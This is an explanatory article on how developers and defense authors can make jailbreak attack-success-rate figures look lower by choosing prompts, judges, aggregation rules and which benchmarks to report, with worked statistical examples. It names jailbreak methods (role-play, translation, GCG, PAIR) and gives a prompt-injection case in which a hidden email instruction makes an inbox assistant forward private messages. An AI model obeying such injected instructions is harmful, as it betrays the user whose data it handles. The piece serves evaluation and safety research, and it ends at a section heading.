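# Selective reporting of jailbreak benchmark results by AI developers and defense authors

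## Jailbreak scores and the choices behind them

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI system to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. A chatbot that refuses a plain request for a phishing website may comply if the user wraps the request in a role-play or translates it into a language that the model's safety training barely covered. A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful output, and developers usually layer several. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about its GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers that screen for abuse, and offline detection of misuse.

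A jailbreak score measures how often attacks get past those measures. It is usually given as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as having succeeded. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the ASR a "bundled measurement" because it depends on the set of requests, the judge of success and the test protocol as well as the model. Whoever publishes the score has usually chosen most of these.

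### Who publishes scores, and which way they want them to point

Developers publish their jailbreak scores in system cards (some firms call them "model cards"), which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer looks better with a low attack success rate (ASR) or a high refusal rate, which is roughly the inverse. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures equal ASRs of 8.5% and 41% only if every response other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, and a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful.

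Defense authors are researchers who propose a safeguard and report how well it resists attack. SmoothLLM, a typical proposal, runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. These authors, too, benefit from a low ASR, but only on the defended model. They also benefit from a high ASR on the undefended model, because the improvement they claim is the difference between the two rates.

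Attack authors have the opposite incentive. Fang and colleagues compared two published attack results. The QueryAttack paper reported 82.2%, and the Past-Tense paper reported 88.0%. These figures don't settle which attack is better, because the papers used different requests and different target models (GPT-4 for QueryAttack, GPT-4o for Past-Tense).

Outside testers measure models they didn't build. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers systems from several competing firms. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for the consortium MLCommons. Outside testers have no obvious reason to want a high or low number for any particular model. However, they sometimes have ties to the industry, and the MLCommons author list includes people at Google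 DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

### What the attack success rate counts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common form of the measure. Take *n* harmful requests, and call the *i*-th one $q_i$. The attack gets up to *K* attempts at each request, and attempt *t* at request *i* produces the response $y_{it}$. A judge *J*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, marks each response 1 if it counts as a successful jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't. Then

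$$ASR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if at least one attempt at request *i* passes the judge, and 0 otherwise. $K_i$ is the number of attempts the tester made at that request, which may be smaller than *K* because many testers stop at the first success.

So the formula counts requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the name itself misleading for this reason: "attack success rate" suggests the fraction of attacks that work, while the number gives the fraction of attack goals that someone reached. With one attempt per request the two coincide. With more they can drift far apart. If every attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

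$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

For *p* = 0.01, this is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, even though the attack itself has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues warn that real attacks may not follow this curve, since some attacks adapt to earlier refusals and some requests are harder than others. Even so, when one success is enough, adding attempts to an existing run can raise the ASR but never lower it.

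A small invented case shows how much room this leaves. A tester takes five harmful requests and sends each one in three fixed wordings, with one response per wording. The judge returns these verdicts:

| Request | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

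Under the formula above, with *K* = 3, four of the five requests count as successes, so the ASR is 80%. A tester who counts only the first attempt, wording A, gets one success in five, or 20%. The responses and the judge's verdicts are the same in both cases. Only the aggregation rule, which turns several attempts at one request into a single success or failure, is different. A defense author could report 20% and an attack author 80%, and both figures would be correct.

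A rule that counts individual responses gives 33%, since five of the fifteen succeeded. A rule that counts only the best single wording gives 60%, since wording C breaks three requests. Readers can't reliably tell from a label which rule was used. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for the any-success rule (80% in the example) in a large comparison of 17 attacks, and for the best-single-wording rule (60%) in the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack. They also describe a published comparison that scored one attack on a single response per request and another on the best of 392.

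### What the reporter decides

The aggregation rule is one of six things that the person reporting an ASR normally gets to set.

- The prompts. The reporter chooses which harmful requests to test, how many, and whether to take them from a public benchmark or write new ones.
- The judge. The crudest judge is a list of stock refusal phrases, and any response that contains none of them counts as a success. For one attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, this method gave 96.0% where a model grading the substance of the answers gave 2.7%.
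- The attack and its settings. Besides picking the attack, the reporter decides how long it may search, whether it may use the model's internal parameters, and whether the attacker may tune it on the same requests that later produce the score.
- The number of attempts per request. This and the previous item together make up the attack configuration.
- The aggregation rule.
- The system under test. This can be a bare model or a product with input and output filters around it. It also has a configuration of its own, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are.

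The last item is easy to overlook because tables often give only a model's name. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than bare models, which seems right, so a rate for a bare model and a rate for a finished product don't belong in the same column. Temperature also matters because a model's responses vary more from one attempt to the next at higher settings, so a refusal on the first attempt is weaker evidence that the model will refuse on the fiftieth.

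None of these choices is improper, and every test requires them. They become a problem when readers can't see them. Chouldechova and colleagues report from their reading of the literature that authors frequently define ASR ambiguously and often omit its computation from their released code. Nguyen and colleagues, who study this problem, concede that the thesis behind their study does not fully specify which candidate responses each judge received.

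### The main benchmarks

A jailbreak benchmark is a published set of harmful requests, often packaged with attacks and a judge. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions from 2023, is the oldest in common use. *Behind the Mask* (2025), which introduces a rival dataset of disguised requests, notes that AdvBench's prompts tend to state their harmful intent directly. The list also has defects. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), several dozen of its entries are in effect requests for bomb-building instructions, and one is for a music video, which a text model cannot make.

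HarmBench, released in 2024, is a standardized framework for comparing automated attacks and models' resistance to them, with specially trained classifiers as judges. JailbreakBench, from the same year, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones and adds a public leaderboard and fixed rules about what an attacker may do. The rules exclude attacks that alter the system prompt or write the opening words of the model's answer, according to the paper *JailbreakBench* (2024), which calls the benchmark an initial pass at standardization.

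StrongREJECT is best known for its scoring method, which asks how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions. As Nguyen and colleagues set it out, a grader rates how specific the answer is (*s*) and how convincing (*c*), each from 1 to 5, and records whether the model refused (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0). The score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0. A vague reply that doesn't refuse, rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, scores 0.375. That reply is a failed attack under the 0.5 cutoff used by Nguyen and colleagues, but it would count as a success if replies were only checked against a list of refusal phrases.

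AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a general safety benchmark with more than 24,000 test prompts per language, some public and some private. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark builds on it by sending each request twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. Its headline figure, the Resilience Gap, is the rate of safe responses without the attack minus the rate with it. Across eight models, Maple and colleagues found that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. That could be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues also suspect that the judge made errors, or that the models recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. A model with a small gap may still give many unsafe responses without any attack, so readers need both rates.

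These five are a small part of what a reporter can choose from. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210. The two collections surely overlap, and both cover much more than jailbreaks, including bias and toxicity. The most careful count of jailbreak benchmarks is in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which searched for every qualifying benchmark paper between November 2022 and November 2024 and found 12, alongside 246 other jailbreak papers. That search ended almost two years ago, so the number is probably a good deal higher now. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), an ordinary study of defenses, names 13 safety benchmarks in its background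 section.

A shared label doesn't make their results comparable either. Solanke found that some benchmarks' success rates count every successful jailbreak, while others merge successes that use the same strategy or grade them by severity. A benchmark's popularity is also a weak guide to its quality. AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations by Solanke's count, but it has never passed peer review. Two teams that use the same benchmark may still not run the same test. Chu and colleagues could run only 39% of the benchmark repositories in their study, which also covered prompt injection and hallucination, without modifying the code, and they note that different users' repairs may lead to different results.

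### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection results are also reported as an "attack success rate". In these attacks, hostile instructions arrive in material that the system reads while doing its job, such as a web page or an email. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and distinguishes it from jailbreaking by who mounts the attack. A jailbreaker is the system's main user and wants something the developer has forbidden, while an injection comes from a third party and the user is often the victim. For example, an assistant summarizing an inbox might obey a hidden instruction in an email to forward private messages. That would be a serious failure, but a jailbreak judge might find nothing to flag in what the assistant wrote.

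The terminology is confusing because NIST also recognizes *direct* prompt injection, in which the user's instructions override those of the application's designer, and this overlaps with jailbreaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note on an earlier edition of the NIST document, Willison objected that it had wrongly classified jailbreaks as prompt injection. When interpreting scores, it is more useful to ask where the hostile text came from than which term applies.

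Jailbreak benchmarks mostly grade what a model writes, while injection benchmarks such as AgentDojo and WASP place an agent (a model that can use tools) in a simulated environment and check what it does. WASP has two success rates, one for diverting the agent from the user's task and one for getting it to finish the attacker's. Maple and colleagues note this in explaining why such tests fall outside their own benchmark. A table that ranks developers by "attack success rate" could put one firm's injection figure next to another's jailbreak figure, and the column heading would not show that they measure different things.

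## What selective reporting is and how it biases a score

Selective reporting means publishing some of the available results because they are favorable, without telling readers what is missing. For a defender, a favorable result is usually a low attack success rate. A result can be smaller than a whole benchmark. For example, an author who grades one set of saved responses with two judges has two results, and publishing only the lower one can be selective reporting.

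The main difficulty is telling whether a reporter chose results because of their scores. A useful test is whether the reporter would have printed the same results if the scores had come out the other way round. An author who fixed the choice in advance, or followed a rule that doesn't depend on the scores, passes. Medicine has a similar test. *RoB 2 Domain 5* (2020), a training session from Cochrane, an organization known for reviewing medical evidence, teaches reviewers to ask whether trialists probably used the results to choose which number to report from several eligible measurements or analyses. The test is limited to eligible measurements because rejecting a broken one in favor of a sound one is good practice.

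### Other reasons a score can mislead

Selective reporting does not change the model, and every published number can be correct. Training on the test is a different problem because it does change the model. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) built "cheating" models by fine-tuning small, old language models directly on HELM, a public benchmark suite. A developer could similarly train a model to refuse the requests in AdvBench, and the resulting score would mislead even if the developer published all its results.

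Testing with weak attacks is harder to tell apart from selective reporting. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) discusses R2D2, a model trained to resist an automated attack called GCG. R2D2 also holds up fairly well against attacks that resemble GCG, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. A defense author who tests such a model only on GCG and similar attacks will report a low ASR. The published table would look the same whether the author never thought of PAIR, which is poor testing, or ran PAIR and dropped the result, which is selective reporting.

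Honest mistakes can bias a score without any selection. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling invisible whitespace characters in attack code can reduce GCG's success rate by 28%. Such errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a bug in an attack usually weakens it and makes the defense look stronger. Authors introduce selection when they look for bugs only after seeing a score they dislike.

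Fabrication means reporting a number that no test produced. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) section, which applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research, so a flagrant case of selective reporting could qualify. Most cases are probably much milder, and the rules normally wouldn't cover a company's system card.

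### Hard cases

A developer that drops a benchmark on which every model now scores near zero is giving up a flattering number, so it lacks the usual motive for selective reporting, and a sentence announcing the change is enough. It is reporting selectively if it keeps running the benchmark internally, sees the attack success rate jump from 1% to 9% on a new model, and doesn't disclose the result. Defense authors have a different incentive. If the undefended model already scores near zero, the defense has no room to show an improvement, so dropping that benchmark makes the defense look more useful. Dropping it may still be reasonable, but readers should know about it.

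The standard example of selective reporting is an author who runs eight benchmarks and reports three. This introduces bias if the three are the lowest scores, but not if the author chose them before running anything. With a true ASR of 10% on all eight benchmarks and 100 prompts in each, the lowest three would average about 7.3%. If the author gave the other five scores in a note, the case would no longer fit the definition, even with the same main table. A note that only mentions five other benchmarks is a partial fix, because readers know that the author selected results but can't tell how much it mattered.

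If an author never runs a test they expect to go badly, the definition of selective reporting doesn't apply, because there is no result to withhold. "Selective testing" is a better name for this. It can bias the published score in the same direction, because the author leaves out tests based on the results they expect. It is also harder to prove, because there is no unpublished score to find.

Replacing a judge after seeing the results can be right. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 final responses that one model gave to a translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A refusal-phrase judge can count those as successes, so an author who notices this should switch judges. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) accept such changes when the researchers justify and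 document them.

People tend to check for the errors that hurt their own results. In a hypothetical case, a judge marks 20 of 100 responses as successful jailbreaks. Six of those verdicts are wrong, and the judge has also missed five real successes, so the correct attack success rate is 19%. A defense author who rereads only the 20 marked responses will find the six mistakes, remove them and report 14%, which is too low even though each correction is right. The author should check a sample of responses with each verdict, apply the new judge to every system in the comparison, and publish the old scores next to the new ones. A defense author may still have a valid complaint about a judge. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges produce more false alarms on models with one kind of defense ("circuit breakers") than on undefended models.

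The last case is a developer who publishes only the score with filters on. If the score is clearly labeled and users always get the filters, it describes the product fairly. It becomes selective reporting if the developer also has a score for the model without filters and withholds it because it looks bad. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, use the term more loosely, for publishing either kind of result without the other, whatever the motive. They have good reason to want both, because a post-mitigation test can't show whether a model that refuses dangerous requests has dangerous abilities behind the refusals.

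However, their "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, so it is useful for measuring what the model can do, but its ASR would be close to 100% and uninformative. For a jailbreak score, the more informative missing number is usually the ASR of the refusal-trained model without its outer filters, which shows how much protection remains once an attacker gets past them. Companies can have legitimate security reasons to withhold details, in which case Bowen and colleagues suggest sharing them with government bodies. But security is also a convenient excuse, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's concern is real.

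### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists described the general problem before jailbreak benchmarks existed. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data. They ran a deliberately absurd experiment to show what those decisions permit. They reported that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The students were real and the statistics were correct, but the first write-up left out a third song, about ten other questions put to the students, and repeated checks for significance after roughly every ten participants. It also gave only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment,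 the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which there was no effect to find. At the usual significance threshold, 5% of these should give a false positive. Measuring two correlated outcomes and reporting either one or their average, whichever was significant, raised the rate to 9.5%. When the simulated researcher could also add participants after a first look at the results, choose whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

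None of this requires deliberate fishing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, came to regret that word, along with "p-hacking", because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the problem can't be theirs. Write *y* for the data, $\phi$ for all the choices about how to analyze them, and *T* for the result. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$. One who fishes tries many options and reports the best, $T(y;\phi_{best}(y))$. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between,

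$$T(y;\phi(y))$$

where they run a single analysis but would have run a different one had the data looked different. A defense author who skims the responses, settles on a judge that seems sensible for them, and computes one ASR is in this position. The choice may be perfectly reasonable and still depend on what the author saw.

The false-positive rates from psychology don't carry over to jailbreak results, because psychologists usually need a p-value below a threshold, while someone reporting jailbreak results just wants a lower number. The mechanism still applies, and Nießl and colleagues measured it in a setting closer to AI benchmarks. They took a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 datasets and reanalyzed it under every combination of nine dataset selections, two performance measures, four treatments of missing values and four ways of averaging, which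 produced 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked third at best.

Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that only someone intending to cheat would try all 288 combinations, so they also simulated a researcher who favors one method and improves its rank by changing one choice at a time. For eight of the 13 methods, this reached the best rank found in any of the 288 combinations, and most methods needed no more than two changes.

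*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard algorithms on 66 datasets and showed that choosing which datasets to report can make the algorithm that is worse on average look better. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reviewed papers proposing ways to choose input variables for a model, and found that new methods generally win more often when their authors test them on fewer datasets and against fewer rivals. This pattern is at most suggestive of selective reporting, because some authors may run small comparisons only because their computing budget is small, and a bigger comparison is harder to win anyway.

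### The argument for a downward bias

Applied to jailbreak scores published by defenders, the argument goes like this:

1. Many test configurations are defensible.
2. They give different scores.
3. The reporter sees the scores, or can predict them, before choosing which to publish.
4. The reporter prefers a low rate, and this preference affects the choice.
5. Readers don't learn what the reporter omitted.
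6. Therefore the printed rate is biased low.

Defensible methods still produce a wide range of scores, though narrower than the range across all methods. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model using several setups that a careful researcher might have chosen, and among those that kept the system prompt, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. The objection to premise 1 that the most striking differences between scores come from methods nobody should use is therefore only partly right. It does apply when, for example, a refusal-phrase judge and a more careful one disagree widely about the same attack, because that gap mostly shows that one judge is bad.

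Premise 2 is true but may not matter much. Gelman and Loken grant that flexible analysis is not a big problem when real differences are large and measurements are precise. A defense that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 5% will look good under almost any sensible configuration. The argument is stronger when a developer claims a rate of 8% against a competitor's 12%.

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that few academic groups have the compute to repeat an attack like GCG under many configurations. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's computation) per prompt for GCG at its default settings. But regrading saved responses with another judge takes relatively little compute, and recomputing the score under another aggregation rule takes almost none. An author who knows how a defense works can also often guess which attacks it will handle badly.

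Premise 4 seems the weakest, because people can have an incentive to report low rates without acting on it. A developer that publishes an implausibly low ASR risks embarrassment if outsiders break the model within days. Some omissions also go against the reporter's interest. In 2025, for example, Bowen and colleagues criticized Anthropic for reporting the dangerous capabilities of a low-refusal version of its models while leaving out results with safeguards on. However, a preference for low rates can affect reporting without being conscious. Simmons and colleagues assume that most researchers are honest, and blame a tendency to read ambiguity in one's own favor. We would need evidence beyond the incentive itself to know how strongly this tendency affects people who report jailbreak scores.

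Expert readers can notice when a well-known benchmark is missing and can inspect the code, which could be an objection to premise 5. But they can't tell whether the reporter ran the benchmark and disliked the result or, as Nießl and colleagues point out, when the reporter made a choice. Simmons and colleagues doubted that posting materials and data would solve the problem, because few readers have time to reanalyze them and an author who omits a condition from the paper can omit it from the files too. Even without premise 5, the lowest of ten scores is a low estimate. If readers are told how the score was chosen, they can correct for this.

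The claim that selective reporting makes an ASR too low needs a reference point. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR estimates an underlying probability, which is defined only once somebody has specified which harmful requests matter, what counts as success and what the attacker may do. Different specifications have different true rates. A reasonable reference point is the average over the configurations that the reporter would have accepted before seeing any scores, and selection puts the reported rate below that average. The reported rate may not be lower than what real attackers would achieve, because a lenient judge could leave even a cherry-picked ASR too high.

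### How far the lowest score falls

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the bias. Suppose a reporter runs *m* benchmarks and publishes only the lowest ASR. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$E[\text{lowest}] \approx \mu - c_m\,\sigma$$

where $c_m$ is how far below the mean the lowest of *m* normal draws falls on average, measured in standard deviations. For ten draws it is about 1.54.

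Start with a model whose true ASR is 10% on every benchmark. With 100 prompts per benchmark, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. The expected lowest of ten scores is then 10 − 1.54 × 3, about 5.4%. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of successes gives about 5.7%.) The reporter has nearly halved the apparent ASR without changing the model, and entirely by luck. With 1,000 prompts per benchmark, the standard error is 0.95 points and the expected lowest is about 8.5%.

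Now suppose the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so that the model's true rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even if each benchmark had unlimited prompts, the lowest of ten rates would average about 7.7%.

| Benchmarks run | True rate 10%, 100 prompts each | True rate 10%, 1,000 prompts each | True rates differ (mean 20%, SD 8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
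| 2 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 8.2% | 5.1% |

Using more prompts reduces the bias only when the variation in scores is sampling noise. Beyer and colleagues report that jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts and cite evaluations that used 40 or 50, so noise is often a large part of the variation. When the benchmarks truly differ, larger samples do very little. With 100 prompts in each, noise would lower the expected lowest score to about 6.3%. With 1,000 it would be 7.5%, and no number of prompts would bring it above 7.7%.

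Replication also gives different results in the two situations. If the 5.4% was luck, a fresh run of the same benchmark with new prompts should come out near 10%. If the reporter picked an easy benchmark, a fresh run will confirm the low score, which is accurate for that benchmark but misleading when treated as typical.

Correlation between scores makes the bias smaller. Simmons and colleagues note that two perfectly correlated measures amount to the same measure, so choosing between them gains nothing. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the drop is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the expected lowest of ten rises from 5.4% to 6.7% in the 100-prompt case and from 7.7% to 11.3% where the benchmarks differ. Jailbreak benchmarks probably are correlated, since a model that is weak on one is likely to be weak on others and some benchmarks reuse prompts. But if the 8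 points come from comparing one model's own ten scores, applying this discount would count the correlation twice, because a weakness that affects all ten equally doesn't add to their spread. In that case, the full reduction to 7.7% applies.

The same formula covers selective testing. Suppose an author runs only the benchmark with the lowest predicted ASR, and the predictions correlate at *r* with the true rates. The formula's expected drop is then multiplied by *r*. With *r* = 0.5 and ten benchmarks whose true rates average 20%, the one published score would average 13.8%. Prediction doesn't lower the expected score if the model has the same true rate on every benchmark, because nobody can forecast sampling noise.

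A bias of this size can reverse a ranking. If a developer's model has a true ASR of 10% and the developer publishes the lowest of ten 100-prompt scores, its published score will average about 5.4%. A competitor whose model has a true ASR of 8%, and who publishes the score from a single benchmark run, will average 8% and appear to have the weaker safeguards.

Defense authors who report only their largest improvement can benefit from chance in two ways, because the undefended model's ASR may come out too high and the defended model's too low. If a defense truly cuts the ASR from 50% to 10% and is tested on ten benchmarks, with separate sets of 100 prompts for the defended and undefended models, the standard error of each difference is about 5.8 points. The largest of the ten improvements would then average around 49 points, when the true figure is 40. Using the same prompts for both models,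 as most authors presumably do, would usually reduce the exaggeration, because a prompt that jailbreaks the defended model will tend to jailbreak the undefended one too.

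## How the choice of prompts and judge changes the score

Changing only the harmful requests, or only the judge, can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points. Most of the evidence for this comes from papers on attacks, whose authors usually want a high rate, so it doesn't show that developers or defense authors choose prompts or judges to get a low one.

### Harmless requests in a harmful set

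The comparison of 17 attacks that used the "Top-1" label used its own set of 160 harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Even without any attack, between 31% (for Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (for Vicuna 7B) of the requests counted as successes, and in some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

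Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites' subscription model works. A model that answers these hasn't failed. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the ten begin with "Can you", so they ask whether the model is able to do something forbidden without asking it to do it. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and responded to the two harmless requests by asking for more details. Chouldechova and colleagues call the comparison's conclusion misleading, namely that jailbreaks in this category succeed more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's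 explicit ban.

They published an item-by-item review of only those ten requests, and some of their borderline cases depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a political campaign. So we don't know how much of the 31% to 52% comes from harmless requests, and it could be a lot. If 40 of the 160 requests were harmless, and a model answered all 40 plus 10 of the 120 harmful ones, its ASR would be 50 out of 160, or 31%. Without the harmless requests, it would be 10 out of 120, or 8%.

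The 8% is the better number, and a developer who cleans up a public set in this way improves the test. But a developer who has already seen the responses may be tempted to call a borderline request harmless if the model answered it and harmful if the model refused.

The mix of categories also affects the score, even when every request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates difficulty across categories, so a test might combine a novice-level exam on one subject with a graduate-level exam on another. If two of 16 equally sized categories have an attack success rate of 90% and the overall rate is 40%, leaving those two out lowers the overall rate to about 33%.

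### The same models on different prompts

The cleanest evidence would come from running the same models on several prompt sets with a single judge. Neither Chouldechova and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues provide this, but their papers can be compared because both give rates for unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and judged the responses in three ways.

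| Unmodified requests | Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 160-request set | Its authors' own | 31% | 52% |
| 50 AdvBench requests | Keyword matching | 0% | 30% |
| 50 AdvBench requests | Model following a rubric | 0% | 24% |
| 50 AdvBench requests | Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 4% |

The rows differ in judges and settings as well as prompts. The judge could explain much of the gap for Vicuna. That seems less likely for Llama 2, because keyword matching counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and it still counted none. A report could list the same model at 31% or 0%, both measured without an attack.

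### Requests that any model refuses

A developer who wants a low attack success rate can fill a test with requests so blatant that any model refuses them. Some good benchmarks come close to this by design. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, selected 313 requests after checking that the latest models from the major providers refused them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, collected 180 core requests that all five of their test models refuse.

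Both teams had a sound reason to choose requests that fail without an attack, since researchers learn nothing about an attack from a request that the model would answer anyway. But if a developer sent these requests unmodified to one of the models used in the selection, the ASR would be close to 0% because the requests were chosen to fail on that model. It would probably be low for that model's successors too.

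Blatant requests can still produce high scores under attack. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on their 313 requests and scored the responses from 0 to 1. With the best jailbreak for each request, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing blatant requests to get a low score therefore works best for a developer who reports refusals of requests made without a jailbreak, or who uses weak attacks.

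Huang and colleagues left Mixtral, a popular open-weight model, out of their study because it failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench prompts in early tests. Excluding it is defensible when choosing models for an attack benchmark, but their results therefore provide little evidence about weakly protected models.

Repeated requests in a prompt set can also favor a model, though less noticeably. Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 AdvBench requests from a subset that earlier researchers had made to remove the set's many duplicates, but the 50 still include three requests about making explosives and three about hacking government databases. Those six requests make up 12% of the score. A developer whose model handles both subjects well gets credit for each three times.

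Some requests have no good answer. Souly and colleagues cite one that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any, and another that asks for classified information about nuclear weapons. Such a request raises the ASR if the judge only checks for refusals and the model tries to answer, but lowers it if the judge requires useful content, because the attack can almost never succeed. A defender could therefore lower the ASR by keeping unanswerable requests and choosing the stricter judge, and neither choice would look unusual on its own.

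Huang and colleagues reviewed about 18,000 responses to requests from six existing datasets. They found ambiguous requests, requests that models have no reason to refuse, requests wrapped in artificial scenarios, and requests that become harmless when a word like "illegally" is deleted. They kept 200 requests from a pool of 1,823 and rewrote most of the 200. They also wanted a set of manageable size, so the other 1,623 weren't necessarily defective.

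### How judges came to overstate attacks

Souly and colleagues argued in 2024 that attack authors often exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work, largely because the field had no standard, high-quality benchmark. Their example was a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, GPT-4 didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to be useful.

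They then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models and 17 jailbreaks. They took the median rating, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), as the truth and compared it with the scores from nine automated judges. The table includes six of the judges. "Bias" is the judge's average score minus the human one. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the human ranking. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative number means the rankings tend to run in opposite directions.

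| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Refusal-phrase matching overstated success by almost half the scale, and it tended to favor the jailbreaks that people considered least effective. Souly and colleagues designed the best-performing judge themselves, on a sample of their own prompts, which may have helped it. But HarmBench's classifier, which another team built, did nearly as well, so that advantage doesn't fully explain the result.

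Their explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. They tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping safety-trained models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 ordinary exam questions. A judge that only checks for refusals therefore makes larger errors on some jailbreaks than on others, which distorts comparisons between attacks.

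The moderation API, a filter that flags offensive or dangerous text, was the only judge in the study to understate attack success by a wide margin. It gave the lowest average score of any judge, 0.019, to responses that people rated completely harmless, but it was off by 0.761 on average on responses with some harmful content. A defense author who validated this judge only on failed attacks would find it nearly perfect, and could then use it to report a very low ASR.

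### Keyword matching can err in both directions

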